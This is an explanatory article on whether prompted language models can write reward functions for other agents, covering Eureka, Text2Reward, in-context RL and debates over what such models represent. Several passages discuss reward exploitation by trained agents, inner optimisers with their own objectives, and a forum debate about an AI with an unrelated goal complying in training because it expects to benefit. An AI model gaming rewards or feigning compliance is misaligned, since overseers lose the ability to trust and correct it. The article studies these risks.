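# Meta-reinforcement learning in large language models, and whether prompted models can write reward functions that train other agents

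## Background: rewards, policies and two loops of learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical scores, called rewards. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs and robot controllers. Since 2022 it has also been a common stage in building large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. These models first learn to predict the next word or word fragment in huge bodies of text. The text includes a lot of computer code, so the models can also write programs.

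Researchers combine language models with reinforcement learning in two further ways. In the first, a person describes a task to a model and asks it for a reward function, which is code that scores each step of an agent's behaviour. A separate agent then trains on those scores. In the second, called in-context reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, with the rewards for its earlier attempts included in its prompt (the text it receives as input). Its answers can improve between attempts even though its weights, the numerical settings fixed by training, stay the same. Both practices bear on a dispute about whether a model that does these things represents the environment and the objective in any strong sense, or whether the search around the model, the wording of the prompt or the training data explains the result.

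### A room with a key, a door and a goal

In Farama's *Door Key*, a small grid world from a test suite called MiniGrid, a wall divides a square room in two. The agent starts on the same side as a key. It has to pick up the key, unlock the door in the wall and reach a green square on the other side. On each turn it chooses one of seven actions: turn left, turn right, step forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens a door) and done. Drop and done are not needed in this task. The agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of tiles, each described by three numbers: the kind of object on it, the object's colour and, for a door, whether it is open, closed or locked.

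Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, set out the standard vocabulary for such problems. A state is the situation at a given moment: where the agent stands and which way it faces, whether it holds the key, whether the door is locked. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses, usually a neural network that gives each action a probability in each state. Training aims at a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

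Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.9 received 20 steps from now adds about 0.74 to the return. The same reward received 100 steps from now adds about 0.33.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward under its policy. For a competent agent in the key-and-door room, value goes up when it picks up the key and again when it opens the door. For an agent that moves at random, value is close to zero almost everywhere, because it seldom reaches the goal. Some algorithms estimate the value of each action in each state and pick the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely in proportion to the return that tends to follow it.

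### Sparse and dense rewards

The key-and-door room gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed) when the agent reaches the goal, and 0 if it runs out of steps first. An agent that uses half the allowed steps scores 0.55. Picking up the key and opening the door earn nothing. Researchers call such a reward sparse. A dense reward gives the agent informative numbers along the way.

The trouble with a sparse reward is visible in the rule by which direct methods change the policy. If J is the expected return, the direction of improvement is

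∇J = E[ Σ ∇ ln π(Aₜ | Sₜ) · Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ]

where π(Aₜ | Sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action taken, and Q is the return to expect after that action. The first factor points towards weights that make the action more likely, and the second sets how far to go. An agent that has only ever scored zero has an estimate of zero for every Q, so every term vanishes and the policy gets no guidance. The agent has to come upon the goal by accident before it can learn anything about how to get there. *DISCOVER* (2025), a paper on exploration, makes the same point about standard methods in general and adds that such accidents become very improbable in long tasks.

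The chance of reaching a reward through random actions depends on the length of the task. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) analyses a simple chain of N states with two actions in each. One action moves the agent a step forward, the other ends the episode (one complete attempt), and only the last state carries a reward. An agent that chooses at random gets there with probability 1/2^(N−1), so it fails 2^(N−1) − 1 times on average before its first success. That is 1,023 failures for eleven states and more than a million for twenty-one. This is something of a worst case. When the correct action was the same in every state, a simple algorithm with random exploration did solve the chain, apparently because a neural network generalises easily from one state to the next. The key-and-door room is also more forgiving, since a wrong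 turn there only delays the agent.

Even so, a standard algorithm can fail when the room is only modestly larger. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the sparse reward alone with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that limits how far each update can move the policy. After 3,000 episodes, the agents reached the goal 99.8% of the time in a room of five by five tiles, but only 2.3% of the time in a room of eight by eight tiles with the same rules. Adding a bonus for unfamiliar states did not help in the larger room, where the best of three settings reached 0.9%.

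Reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards such as 0.2 for picking up the key, did help. With a hand-written shaped reward, the same PPO algorithm solved the larger room in all of its last hundred episodes on each of the ten random seeds. PPO could evidently learn the behaviour once it was rewarded for intermediate steps.

A drawback of shaping is that it changes what the agent is trained to do. An agent rewarded each time it opens the door can collect reward by opening and shutting it until time runs out. One restricted form of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but most hand-written bonuses do not have that form. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the designer's problem as a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned with the intention and rewards that are well aligned but too sparse to learn from.

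The same difficulty arises in training language models. Yang and colleagues treat the prompt and the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or word fragment) as the action, and the whole response as an episode. The environment only appends the token to the text, so all the randomness comes from the policy, which is the model itself. The reward is typically zero until the response ends. A long mathematical derivation that earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise therefore resembles a very large room with a distant goal.

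### Reward and fitness

The designer of the key-and-door task cares whether the agent reaches the goal, and a bonus for picking up the key is only a means to that end. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalized this distinction in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They used "fitness", a term from evolutionary biology, for the score by which a designer judges an agent, and "reward" for the signal the agent learns from.

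Their first experiment shows how much a good reward function can differ from the measure of fitness. An agent spent 75,000 steps in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness went up by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after each drink thirst came back with a probability of 0.1 per step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and had agents learn from scratch under every one. Many of these functions led to higher fitness than any reward based on hunger alone. The best one gave −0.05 to an agent that was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to one that was only hungry, in effect a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a lot, because some rewards made relief from thirst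 so attractive that the agents drank plenty but ate too seldom.

In a second experiment the agent had to open boxes to find food, and in one version there was no food for the first 10,000 of its 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards favoured opening boxes. Agents with that reward practised on empty boxes and could eat as soon as food appeared, whereas agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning then.

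Singh and colleagues defined the optimal reward as the one that leads to the highest expected fitness. Applied to the policy that comes out of training, the reward design problem reads:

choose R from 𝓡 to maximise E[ F( A(M, R) ) ]

Here M is an environment from the set in which the agent should do well, and 𝓡 is the set of reward functions under consideration. A is the learning procedure, so A(M, R) is the policy that it produces in M under the reward R. F is the fitness of that policy, and E is the average over environments and randomness in training. The original definition applied F to the agent's whole life, including its early mistakes. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that uses a language model to write rewards. It applies F to the trained policy in a single environment, and the designer can learn about F only by submitting policies for a score.

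The formula includes the learning procedure A, so how good a reward function is depends on the learner, and one that works with one algorithm or group of settings may fail with another. Measuring the fitness of a single candidate also takes a complete training run, so any search requires a lot of compute.

For a long time, people mostly searched for reward functions by hand. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled reported designing rewards by manual trial and error. But automatic search is older than language models. Ackley and Littman used evolutionary methods on rewards in 1991, and Singh and colleagues tried every candidate on a list. Niekum (2010) used genetic programming in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, varying small programs over many generations and keeping those that scored best. In early results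 on the food-and-water task, his evolved rewards outperformed the best one from the exhaustive search, and irrelevant random variables slowed the process only a little. None of these methods used information about what the variables meant. A language model reads the task description first, so its first candidate can include a bonus for the key.

### Learning to learn

Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) defines meta-reinforcement learning as an attempt to learn all or part of the reinforcement learning algorithm, which then learns a policy. Suppose there are many rooms, each with a locked door and keys of several colours, and the colour that opens the door differs from room to room. An agent that tries a key, notices if it fails and then tries another would do well in every room. Training across many such rooms can produce this habit.

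*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop, called adaptation, is learning within a single task. The outer loop, called meta-training, draws a task from a collection, runs the inner loop on it and adjusts the inner loop so that it produces better policies. The inner loop doesn't have to change any weights. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a recurrent network, which carries internal activity from step to step, trained by reinforcement learning on a broad range of problems. Once its weights are frozen, the network can still learn on new problems through changes in its activity alone, as long as those problems resemble the ones it trained on.

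Language models can do something similar. Given a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task in the prompt, a model can often handle the next case correctly without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. In in-context reinforcement learning, the prompt contains attempts and their rewards instead of correct answers. The model does this after training, and the ability might come from meta-reinforcement learning, which is training across many rewarded tasks, or it might be a by-product of learning to predict ordinary text.

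### The two loops

A language model can occupy two quite different positions in the key-and-door task.

In iterative reward design, a prompted language model with fixed weights, the designer model, reads a description of the task and often the environment's code. It then writes a reward function, which might give 0.2 the first time the agent holds the key. A separate learner, the sub-agent, trains under that function for thousands of episodes, while the designer model never acts in the environment. Experimenters evaluate the sub-agent and add the result to the designer model's prompt, and the model revises its code. *A Bird's-Eye View* finds this cycle of proposing, training, evaluating and revising in most published methods. Experimenters withhold the reference reward, the human-written one that comes with the environment, so that the model cannot copy it.

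In-context reinforcement learning uses the language model as the agent. The model chooses the turns and steps, the prompt accumulates a record of the model's actions and the rewards that followed, and then the model chooses again.

| | Iterative reward design | In-context reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the language model writes | Code for a reward function | Actions or answers |
| What acts in the environment | A separate sub-agent | The language model |
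| Feedback in the model's prompt | Results of the policy trained on its code | Rewards for its own attempts |
| Which weights change | The sub-agent's | None |
| What remains without the prompt | The reward code and the trained policy | No lasting change |

The loops can overlap. A designer model that writes better code after reading the results of its last attempt is improving from feedback in its prompt, with an entire reward function as its action. Ma and colleagues describe this as in-context improvement. But fitness can also rise from one round to the next because the procedure drew more candidates and kept the best, so a rise does not prove that the model learned from the feedback.

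Meta-reinforcement learning can also include reward design. *Discovering Temporal Structure* describes a method that Veeriah and colleagues published in 2021, in which the outer loop adjusts the reward functions for subgoals while the inner loop trains policies. That outer loop is a training process. In iterative reward design, a prompted model replaces it and can draw only on its earlier training and its prompt.

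### Three senses of "represents"

Suppose a designer model reads about the room and writes a reward with one bonus for the key and a later one for the door. A reader might infer from this reward that the model represents the fact that the door stays locked until the agent has the key, a claim that can have at least three meanings.

It may mean only that the model behaves as if it knew, by writing code that suits a room with a locked door. Success rates and fitness scores are evidence of this behavior. They reveal little about how the model works inside, because very different processes can produce suitable code. The exhaustive search by Singh and colleagues found a thirst penalty that closely fits the rules of its small world, though the search procedure contained no knowledge of thirst.

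It may mean that the model carries the information in decodable form. To test this, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, on the network's internal activity as it processes descriptions of rooms with locked and unlocked doors. If the probe can distinguish the two in descriptions it was not trained on, the information is present. The network might still not use it, and its activity could differ merely because only one text contains the word "locked".

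Or it may mean that the model uses the information to produce its output, which researchers have to intervene to test. They keep the prompt the same, alter the internal activity to match the activity for an unlocked door, and check whether the model drops the bonus for the key. The change in the output has to be specific. If the model just writes broken code, the intervention has damaged the network without showing what that activity was for.

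## What different readings make of a model that writes rewards

Suppose a designer model reads a description of the key-and-door room and writes a reward function, and an agent trained on that function reaches the goal nearly every time. On the knowledge reading, this shows that the model knows something about the room and the goal. On the pipeline reading, the credit belongs to what surrounds the model: the prompt, the code in its training data and the search that discards bad attempts. On the outcome reading, the only question is whether the trained agent does what people meant it to do, regardless of what the model knows.

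### The knowledge reading

The argument from a working reward to knowledge in the model runs as follows.

1. The task is unfamiliar: the designer model's training data included no reward for it or for a close relative.
2. A standard agent fails on the sparse reward alone and succeeds on the model's reward.
3. A reward can make that difference only if it separates progress from failure, that is, if it tends to give higher scores to behaviour that brings success closer.
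4. Which behaviour brings success closer depends on the rules of the environment and on the goal.
5. The reward code therefore contains information about both.
6. The designer model supplied that information. It did not come from the prompt or from selection among many candidates.
7. So the designer model had knowledge of the environment and the goal, at least in the sense that it behaved as if it knew.

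A little mathematics shows why premises 3 and 4 are plausible. Let V*(s) be the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s. Suppose the designer adds the discounted change in V* to the ordinary reward r for each step from s to the next state s′:

r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

If actions have predictable effects, this sum is zero for the best action and negative for every worse one. For an agent 20 steps from a goal worth 0.9, with γ at 0.99, a correct step scores 0 and a wrong turn that leaves it 21 steps away scores about −0.015. An agent that looked only one step ahead would behave perfectly under this reward, so writing it amounts to solving the task. Practical rewards are much cruder. A bonus of 0.2 for holding the key can be enough for an agent to learn the task, even though it gives no guidance on how to reach the key. A working reward may therefore reflect only modest knowledge.

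The closest formal support is a theorem about agents that act in an environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can pursue many different goals and never falls too far short of the best possible performance, it must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training. An observer can recover that model from the agent's choices.

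Suppose a worn lock opens on only some turns of the key. The observer asks the agent to commit to one of two goals, that the lock opens at most k times in ten tries or that it opens more than k times, and repeats the question for different values of k. A competent agent picks the likelier goal each time. If it switches at around k = 7, the lock probably opens on about seven tries in ten. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information for an observer to compute a model.

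Neither result covers a model that writes rewards. Such a model usually writes for one goal at a time, and nobody has bounded its errors across many goals. A comparable test would have it write rewards for many goals in the same environment and check whether they all fit one consistent set of rules. Even a good result would only be evidence about the model's behaviour.

### The pipeline reading

On the pipeline reading, premise 6 is false, and often premise 1 is too. Many prompts include the environment's code, and the code for the key-and-door room must have variables for what the agent carries and whether the door is locked. A model given these variables already has most of the list of things worth rewarding. It still has to choose which ones to reward and by how much. That takes some knowledge, but much less than working out the rules unaided.

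A model's skill at writing rewards may come partly from its training data, since popular test environments are public and the model may have seen similar rewards written by people. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) checks for this kind of exposure in mathematics by giving language models only the first part of a benchmark question and measuring how often they complete the question and answer it correctly. Qwen3, an openly available language model, and its predecessor Qwen2.5 both showed pronounced signs of having seen the questions in training. The study also uses newly generated arithmetic problems, which a model cannot have memorised. A similar test of reward design would use an environment with newly invented rules.

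Search can also make a weak designer look like a strong one. If each draft independently has a one-in-ten chance of working, the chance that at least one of 16 works is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. With 80 drafts it is over 99.9%. A report that gives only the best reward would look much the same for a model whose drafts work one time in ten as for a model whose drafts nearly always work.

Premise 3 has a separate problem when the sub-agent is another language model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) discusses the "spurious-reward paradox", in which language models do better on benchmarks after training on weak or incorrect rewards. Some of these experiments assigned rewards at random. Random rewards cannot distinguish progress from failure, so the improvement must have another source. One possibility is that training made the model more likely to give answers it had already memorised.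 Premise 3 is better supported for a robot controller that starts with random weights, because it has no memorised answers.

The pipeline reading still leaves the designer model some role in the explanation. Search needs candidates to select from, and arbitrary code would presumably work far less often than one time in ten. But Niekum's genetic programming found good rewards without a language model. How much the model contributes therefore depends largely on how often its single drafts succeed, and on how unfamiliar the environment is when they do.

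### The outcome reading

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares starts from the observation that a superintelligent machine would do what it was programmed to do, which might not be what people intended. He wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The paper is about systems much more powerful than robot controllers, but a reward function raises the same problem on a small scale because it is also a formal specification of what a person wants.

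The case for the outcome reading is that knowledge is neither sufficient nor necessary for writing a good reward. A designer who knows how the door works may still write a bonus that the agent can exploit, while the exhaustive search by Singh and colleagues found an excellent reward without any knowledge. Anyone who plans to use the trained agent needs to know how it behaves, and watching it is a better way to find out than theorizing about what the designer model knows.

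High fitness is not enough either, because fitness is itself a formal measure and can leave out things people care about, such as whether a robot damages the door on its way through. The outcome reading therefore calls for human judgement of the behaviour as well as a score.

Looking only at outcomes shows how a designer model's rewards perform only in the situations somebody has observed. If the model knows how such environments work, that is a reason to expect its next reward to be sound too. Someone who looks only at outcomes has to test each new task from scratch or rely on a track record without knowing what produced it.

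### Stating an objective and pursuing it

Even if a designer model knows the goal and states it well, whether it would pursue that goal if it were the one acting is a separate question. Matthew Barnett's forum post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) started a long exchange on a larger version of this question.

Barnett addressed Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who are all associated with MIRI. He argued that they had once expected two separate difficulties, specifying an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would and getting an AI to care about maximising that function. In his view, GPT-4 had made the specification problem look easier, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good and generally get a reasonable answer. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

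He also distinguished specifying values from understanding them. An AI that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas people can read a specification and connect it to a separate optimiser. A reward function in code closely fits that description.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because developers would have to get all of it into the system's preferences, which accurate predictions do not achieve. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. He later added a similar note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, his essay about a genie that grants a wish in a disastrous way. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim Barnett had explicitly disowned. Bensinger asked what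 anyone gains by querying a model when they could already query a person, and Barnett said that having the function in a computer was considerably more valuable.

Soares's objection is the one most directly relevant to reward design. He argued that a system can answer ethical dilemmas as well as a person and still be unable to identify concepts that remain good under strong optimisation. Reward-writing is in one way a better test of this than conversation, because the sub-agent optimises the specification, often over thousands of episodes, and may expose gaps that no one would notice by reading the code. But the objectives are narrow, so success at specifying "open the door and reach the green square" is weak evidence about specifying human values.

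Barnett had suggested that people could use a language model's verdicts as a value function. One reply in the exchange asked what a second system, the one that acts, would learn if those verdicts served as its reward. It might aim at outcomes the model rates as good, outcomes the model would rate as good if nobody had tampered with it, or outcomes that really are good. All three aims earn the same reward as long as the ratings are accurate and tampering is impossible, so the second system's success does not show which aim it has, if it has one at all.

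Bensinger's side argued that false beliefs get corrected because they lead to bad predictions, but that nothing comparable corrects preferences. Critics objected that training can penalise unwanted behaviour just as it penalises factual errors. The reply was that an AI with an unrelated goal might comply because it expects to benefit, and its training score would be the same. Both points seem right to me as far as they go, since training can shape behaviour very effectively without determining the reason for it.

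*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives a reason to connect stating a goal with pursuing it. Current AIs have to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motivations, though a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it. Reward-writing experiments do not test this connection, because the model that writes the reward never acts in the environment.

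### Is a model that learns in context an inner optimiser?

A similar dispute concerns models that improve from rewards in their own prompts. An inner optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, is a trained system that itself carries out optimisation. *A review of in-context learning hypotheses for automated AI* raises the concern that if in-context learning is optimisation of this kind, the language model contains a second optimiser, whose objective may differ from the model's own.

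The talk *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning* proposes a bold version of the idea, in which next-token prediction is itself an optimiser that uses gradients inside the network. In ordinary training, gradient descent changes the weights slightly at each step. Under this hypothesis, each layer makes a similar update to the network's activations. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, a forum post, examines two papers on the theory and finds both disappointing.

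Contributors to the online forum LessWrong have also argued over simpler evidence, such as an agent choosing among several slot machines with unknown payouts. With its weights fixed, the agent tries each machine and then stays with the best one. Some contributors saw this as a learning algorithm inside the network, while others saw it as a policy that depends on its observations, much as a program that plays Pong has to track the ball.

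It is hard to distinguish a model that applies a learned rule from one that learns more generally. A weather model that has learned that rain always lasts two days will predict a second wet day after the first. If wet spells vary in length and the pattern drifts over time, a good model has to infer the current pattern from recent days, and its predictions improve as it sees more of them. Such a model looks a lot like a general learner, although it need not search over plans or pursue a goal. A language model may also do something simpler, which sceptics call task location. A few sums in the prompt may only indicate that the task is arithmetic, which the model already learned in training.

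Defenders of the inner-learning view pointed out that ordinary training can respond to an action only after the agent has taken it, so if acting well within an episode requires learning, the network has to do that learning itself. This is a good argument that adaptation happens inside the network, but it doesn't establish whether the adaptation involves search or a separate objective. That question also remains open when researchers train for the ability deliberately, as in Algorithm Distillation, which trains a network to imitate the learning histories of other agents.

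### Where the readings part

The readings lead to different expectations about five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Knowledge reading | Pipeline reading | Outcome reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempts | Often succeed, even under newly invented rules | Succeed mainly in familiar environments | Count only if the agent behaves as intended |
| Removing search or feedback | Costs little | Costs a lot | Matters only if behaviour changes |
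| Match with human intent | Improves with the model's grasp of the goal | Is only as good as the score that guides selection | Can be poor even when reward and fitness are high |
| Rewards in the prompt | False rewards stop or reverse improvement | Much of the improvement survives false rewards | No prediction |
| Internal signals | Track the rules, and altering them changes the reward code in a specific way | Track familiar wording and variable names | No prediction |

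Search and feedback need separate tests. An experimenter could compare five rounds of 16 drafts, with results reported to the model after each round, against 80 drafts written without feedback. Both procedures use the same number of training runs. If they produce equally good rewards, the feedback added nothing, even if fitness rose steadily from round to round.

A model learning in context might do better on later attempts because it learns from the rewards in its prompt, or simply because it has more attempts to look back on. Shuffling the rewards among the attempts removes the information about which ones were good while keeping the text almost the same. A model that learns from reward should then lose most of its improvement, so one that keeps it probably relies on something else in the prompt, such as the earlier answers.

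Internal signals can suggest knowledge that a model lacks or miss knowledge that it has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* raises the question of whether a successful measurement reveals knowledge the model already had or supplies it. A probe with enough capacity of its own might infer from the prompt's text that a door is locked, even if the designer model never did. A probe that finds nothing may have been applied in the wrong place.

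## How a prompted model writes a reward function

A language model can supply rewards by judging an agent's behaviour during training, or by writing scoring code once, after which training continues without the model. Kwon, Xie and colleagues took the first approach in *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), using scores from GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, as rewards for agents learning to negotiate.

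Using a model as the judge takes a large number of queries during training, as Yu, Gileadi and colleagues pointed out in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023). In the key-and-door room, 3,000 episodes would require 3,000 queries at one verdict per episode, and far more at one per step. Reward code takes a single query to write and then runs at every step with very little computation. People can also read it before training starts. But code can use only what the environment exposes as variables, such as whether the agent holds the key, while a model that reads a transcript can assess things nobody has turned into a variable, such as whether a negotiator was polite.

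### A reward for the key-and-door room

The following reward function is illustrative. No model wrote it.

```python
def reward(before, now):
    r = 0.0
    if now.has_key and not before.ever_had_key:
        r += 0.2
    if now.door_open and not before.ever_opened_door:
        r += 0.3
    if before.ever_opened_door:
        r += 0.01 * (before.tiles_to_goal - now.tiles_to_goal)
    if now.at_goal:
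        r += 1.0
    return r
```

Here `before` and `now` describe the room before and after a single step.

| Part of the code | What its writer has to know |
|---|---|
| 0.2 for holding the key | The door is locked and only the key opens it |
| "not ever_had_key" | An agent can drop the key and pick it up again, and would keep doing so if each pickup paid |
| 0.3 for opening the door | The goal is behind the wall, and the door is the only way through |
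| Distance to the goal, but only after the door has opened | Until then, walking towards the goal can lead the agent into the wall |
| 1.0 at the green square | What the person asked for |
| The sizes of the numbers | How the learning algorithm responds to rewards of different sizes |

An agent can't build up reward from the distance term by moving back and forth, because a step back subtracts as much as a step forward adds. The environment's code would supply variables such as `has_key`, or at least the means to compute them. The order of the stages and the guard against rewarding repeated pickups have to come from the designer model or from trial and error. The right reward sizes depend on the learner, so they are hard to settle by reasoning alone.

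Three systems from 2023 handed progressively more of this work to the model.

### Templates and a motion planner

Yu and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed that people tend to tell a robot what to achieve ("stand up") rather than how much torque to apply at the hip. A language model's training text also contains little about low-level motor commands, which differ from one robot to the next. Rewards are a useful intermediate step between instructions and motor commands because they describe outcomes in a form that software can optimise.

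Their system used GPT-4 in two stages. In the first, the model filled in a template of movements the robot can make. Asked to make a robot dog stand on two feet, it specified that the torso should pitch up by 90 degrees, that its centre should be 0.7 metres high and that both front feet should be 0.7 metres off the ground. In the second stage, the model turned this description into calls to a fixed set of functions, which set the parameters of a reward of the form

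R(s, a) = − Σ wᵢ · nᵢ( rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ) )

Each rᵢ measures how far the robot is from meeting one condition. For height, it is the current height minus the target ψ. The function nᵢ converts this gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero, and wᵢ is the weight of the condition. The model could choose targets and switch terms off but could not add new ones.

A motion planner called MuJoCo MPC used these rewards to choose actions, without training a policy. It searched a physics simulation for a short sequence of actions that scored well, carried out the first action and then planned again. This let a person watch the result immediately and ask for changes.

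Yu and colleagues tried the system on 17 tasks, including trotting, rolling over, turning on a tap and opening a drawer. For each task they generated ten responses and ran each one 50 times. The system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a method that had the model combine ready-made skills such as walking or moving the hand to a given position. On a real robot arm, it picked up an apple in seven of ten attempts, picked up a Rubik's cube in seven of ten and opened a drawer in eight of ten.

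Some of this success came from the template. Without it, GPT-4 often responded to a request to open a drawer by writing a reward for the drawer being open but none for moving the hand to the handle. The template for that robot begins with a required line naming the object the palm should move close to, so the researchers had supplied the missing step. The prompt for the robot dog also gave its height when standing upright, about 0.65 metres. A user who asked for a moonwalk had to explain in a later instruction that the robot should walk backwards while its feet swing as if it were going forwards. These details fit the pipeline reading, although the model still had to choose the handle and the 90-degree pitch.

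The template was also the system's main limitation. Somebody had to write a new template for each type of robot body, and its fixed terms could not express a reward that changes over time. Yu and colleagues left the problem of reliably designing rewards from scratch to future work.

### Free-form code for a learning agent

*TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removed the fixed terms. Its designer model, also GPT-4, received a one-sentence instruction and a compact description of the environment, which experts had written as Python classes. The description listed the robot's parts, the objects and their properties, and the prompt also included helper functions for geometry. The model could write any code, including conditions, so a reward for lifting a cube might start only once the gripper held it. If the code crashed, the system returned the error message and the model tried again,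 which reduced the error rate from 10% to almost zero.

A sub-agent then trained on the reward with PPO or soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as or better than policies trained on expert-written rewards, in both success rate and learning speed. The researchers used training settings tuned for the expert rewards, which if anything favoured the experts. They also adapted the template method to the same learning setup. It could handle only two tasks in one of the two benchmarks, partly because its terms treat an object as a single point, which does not suit objects such as an office chair.

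The system also learned six locomotion behaviours for which the researchers had no expert reward to compare against. A one-legged hopper moved forward and did front and back flips, and a four-legged "ant" moved forward, lay down and waved a leg. The researchers themselves judged videos of 100 attempts at each behaviour, and success rates ranged from 94% to 100%.

In some experiments the prompt included one expert-written reward function for a different task. GPT-4 then tended to write functions that rewarded approaching, grasping and lifting in separate stages. Without the example, it usually added the rewards for all the stages together, which worked less well. So at least some of the staged structure came from the example.

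An example could also do harm. On a door-opening task, code written with an example omitted a term for the door's movement, and the agent learned less well than with code written without one. The same code omitted the expert reward's last stage, holding the door steady. Its agent still learned faster than one trained on the expert reward, but it finished the task slightly differently, so whether the result is better depends on whether the door needs to be held steady.

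Xie and colleagues also tried revising rewards in response to comments. They watched videos of the trained agent and looked at its learning curve, then described what was wrong without reading the code. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to nearly 100% when the first draft had been written using an example. Weaker first drafts improved less. Comments could also resolve an ambiguous instruction. The ant had been told only to lie down, and after a comment specified which way up its torso should be, new code produced the intended posture.

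### How Eureka works

Eureka, the system that Ma and colleagues built, automates the feedback and adds a search. For each task it goes through these steps.

1. A script extracts the part of the environment's source code that computes the agent's observations. It leaves out the reference reward and the simulator's internals.
2. GPT-4 reads this code, a short description of the task and some general advice, and writes 16 reward functions independently of one another.
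3. Each function that runs is used to train a separate policy with PPO, and the program measures the fitness of each policy.
4. The program selects the reward whose policy had the highest fitness.
5. It then writes a summary of that policy's training, which lists the fitness and the value of each component of the reward at regular points, with the maximum, mean and minimum.
6. GPT-4 reads the winning code and the summary, and writes 16 revised functions.

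A run lasts five rounds. The prompt keeps only the latest winning reward function and its summary, so the model has no access to older attempts. Ma and colleagues generated 400 candidate rewards per task over five independent runs, and in most experiments they reported the best run. One run took less than a day on a machine with eight GPUs.

The summary is needed because a fitness score alone does not show what went wrong. Suppose an agent in the key-and-door room never reaches the goal. If the summary shows that it collects the key bonus in every episode but never the door bonus, the model can focus its next draft on the door. Eureka's prompt gives similar but more general advice, which is to rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero, and to rescale, rewrite or discard any component that hardly changes during training.

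This advice isn't specific to any task, but the observation code can contain strong hints. For a humanoid robot that has to run as fast as possible, the extracted code already computes a quantity based on the distance to a target and keeps its value from the previous step. The difference between the two values measures progress towards the target, which is very close to what the fitness function measures.

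### A reward for turning an object

One published reward is for a simulated hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. In mathematical form, its final version reads:

difference = |q · g − 1| / 2

rotation = exp(−30 × difference)

closeness = exp(−10 × distance from the object to the nearest fingertip)

spin penalty = exp(−5 × (ω − 0.5)) if ω > 0.5, otherwise 0

reward = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × closeness − 0.2 × spin penalty

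In the first line, q is the object's orientation and g is the target. Each is a quaternion, a set of four numbers that encodes an orientation in three dimensions. When the two quaternions are identical, the product q · g is 1 and the computed difference is zero. But the line contains an error, because every orientation has two quaternions, one the negative of the other. The product can therefore also be −1 for a perfect match, and the code then computes the largest possible difference. Human-written code that Ma and colleagues reprint for another task uses a formula that treats both quaternions alike.

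The rotation line turns the difference into a reward between 0 and 1. The number 30, which GPT-4 had raised from 20, sets how quickly the reward falls as the object turns away from the target. The change lowers the reward from 0.71 to 0.60 for an object 30 degrees off, and from about 0.05 to 0.01 for one 90 degrees off. The agent must therefore align the object more precisely to earn the same reward, and it gets less guidance when the object is far from the target.

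The closeness line rewards the hand for keeping a fingertip near the object. The earlier version added the raw distance to the total reward, so it rewarded the fingers for moving away. GPT-4 corrected this by replacing the raw distance with an exponential.

GPT-4 also added a spin penalty, where ω is the speed at which the object rotates. The penalty is apparently meant to discourage fast spinning, but above the threshold of 0.5 it shrinks as the speed increases. It is close to 1 just above the threshold, 0.08 at a speed of 1, and below 0.001 at a speed of 2. An agent can therefore avoid it by spinning the object either slowly or very fast.

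The last line uses a weighted sum instead of a simple one. The code contains sensible choices about what matters for this task, but the formulas for two of them, orientation and spin, are faulty.

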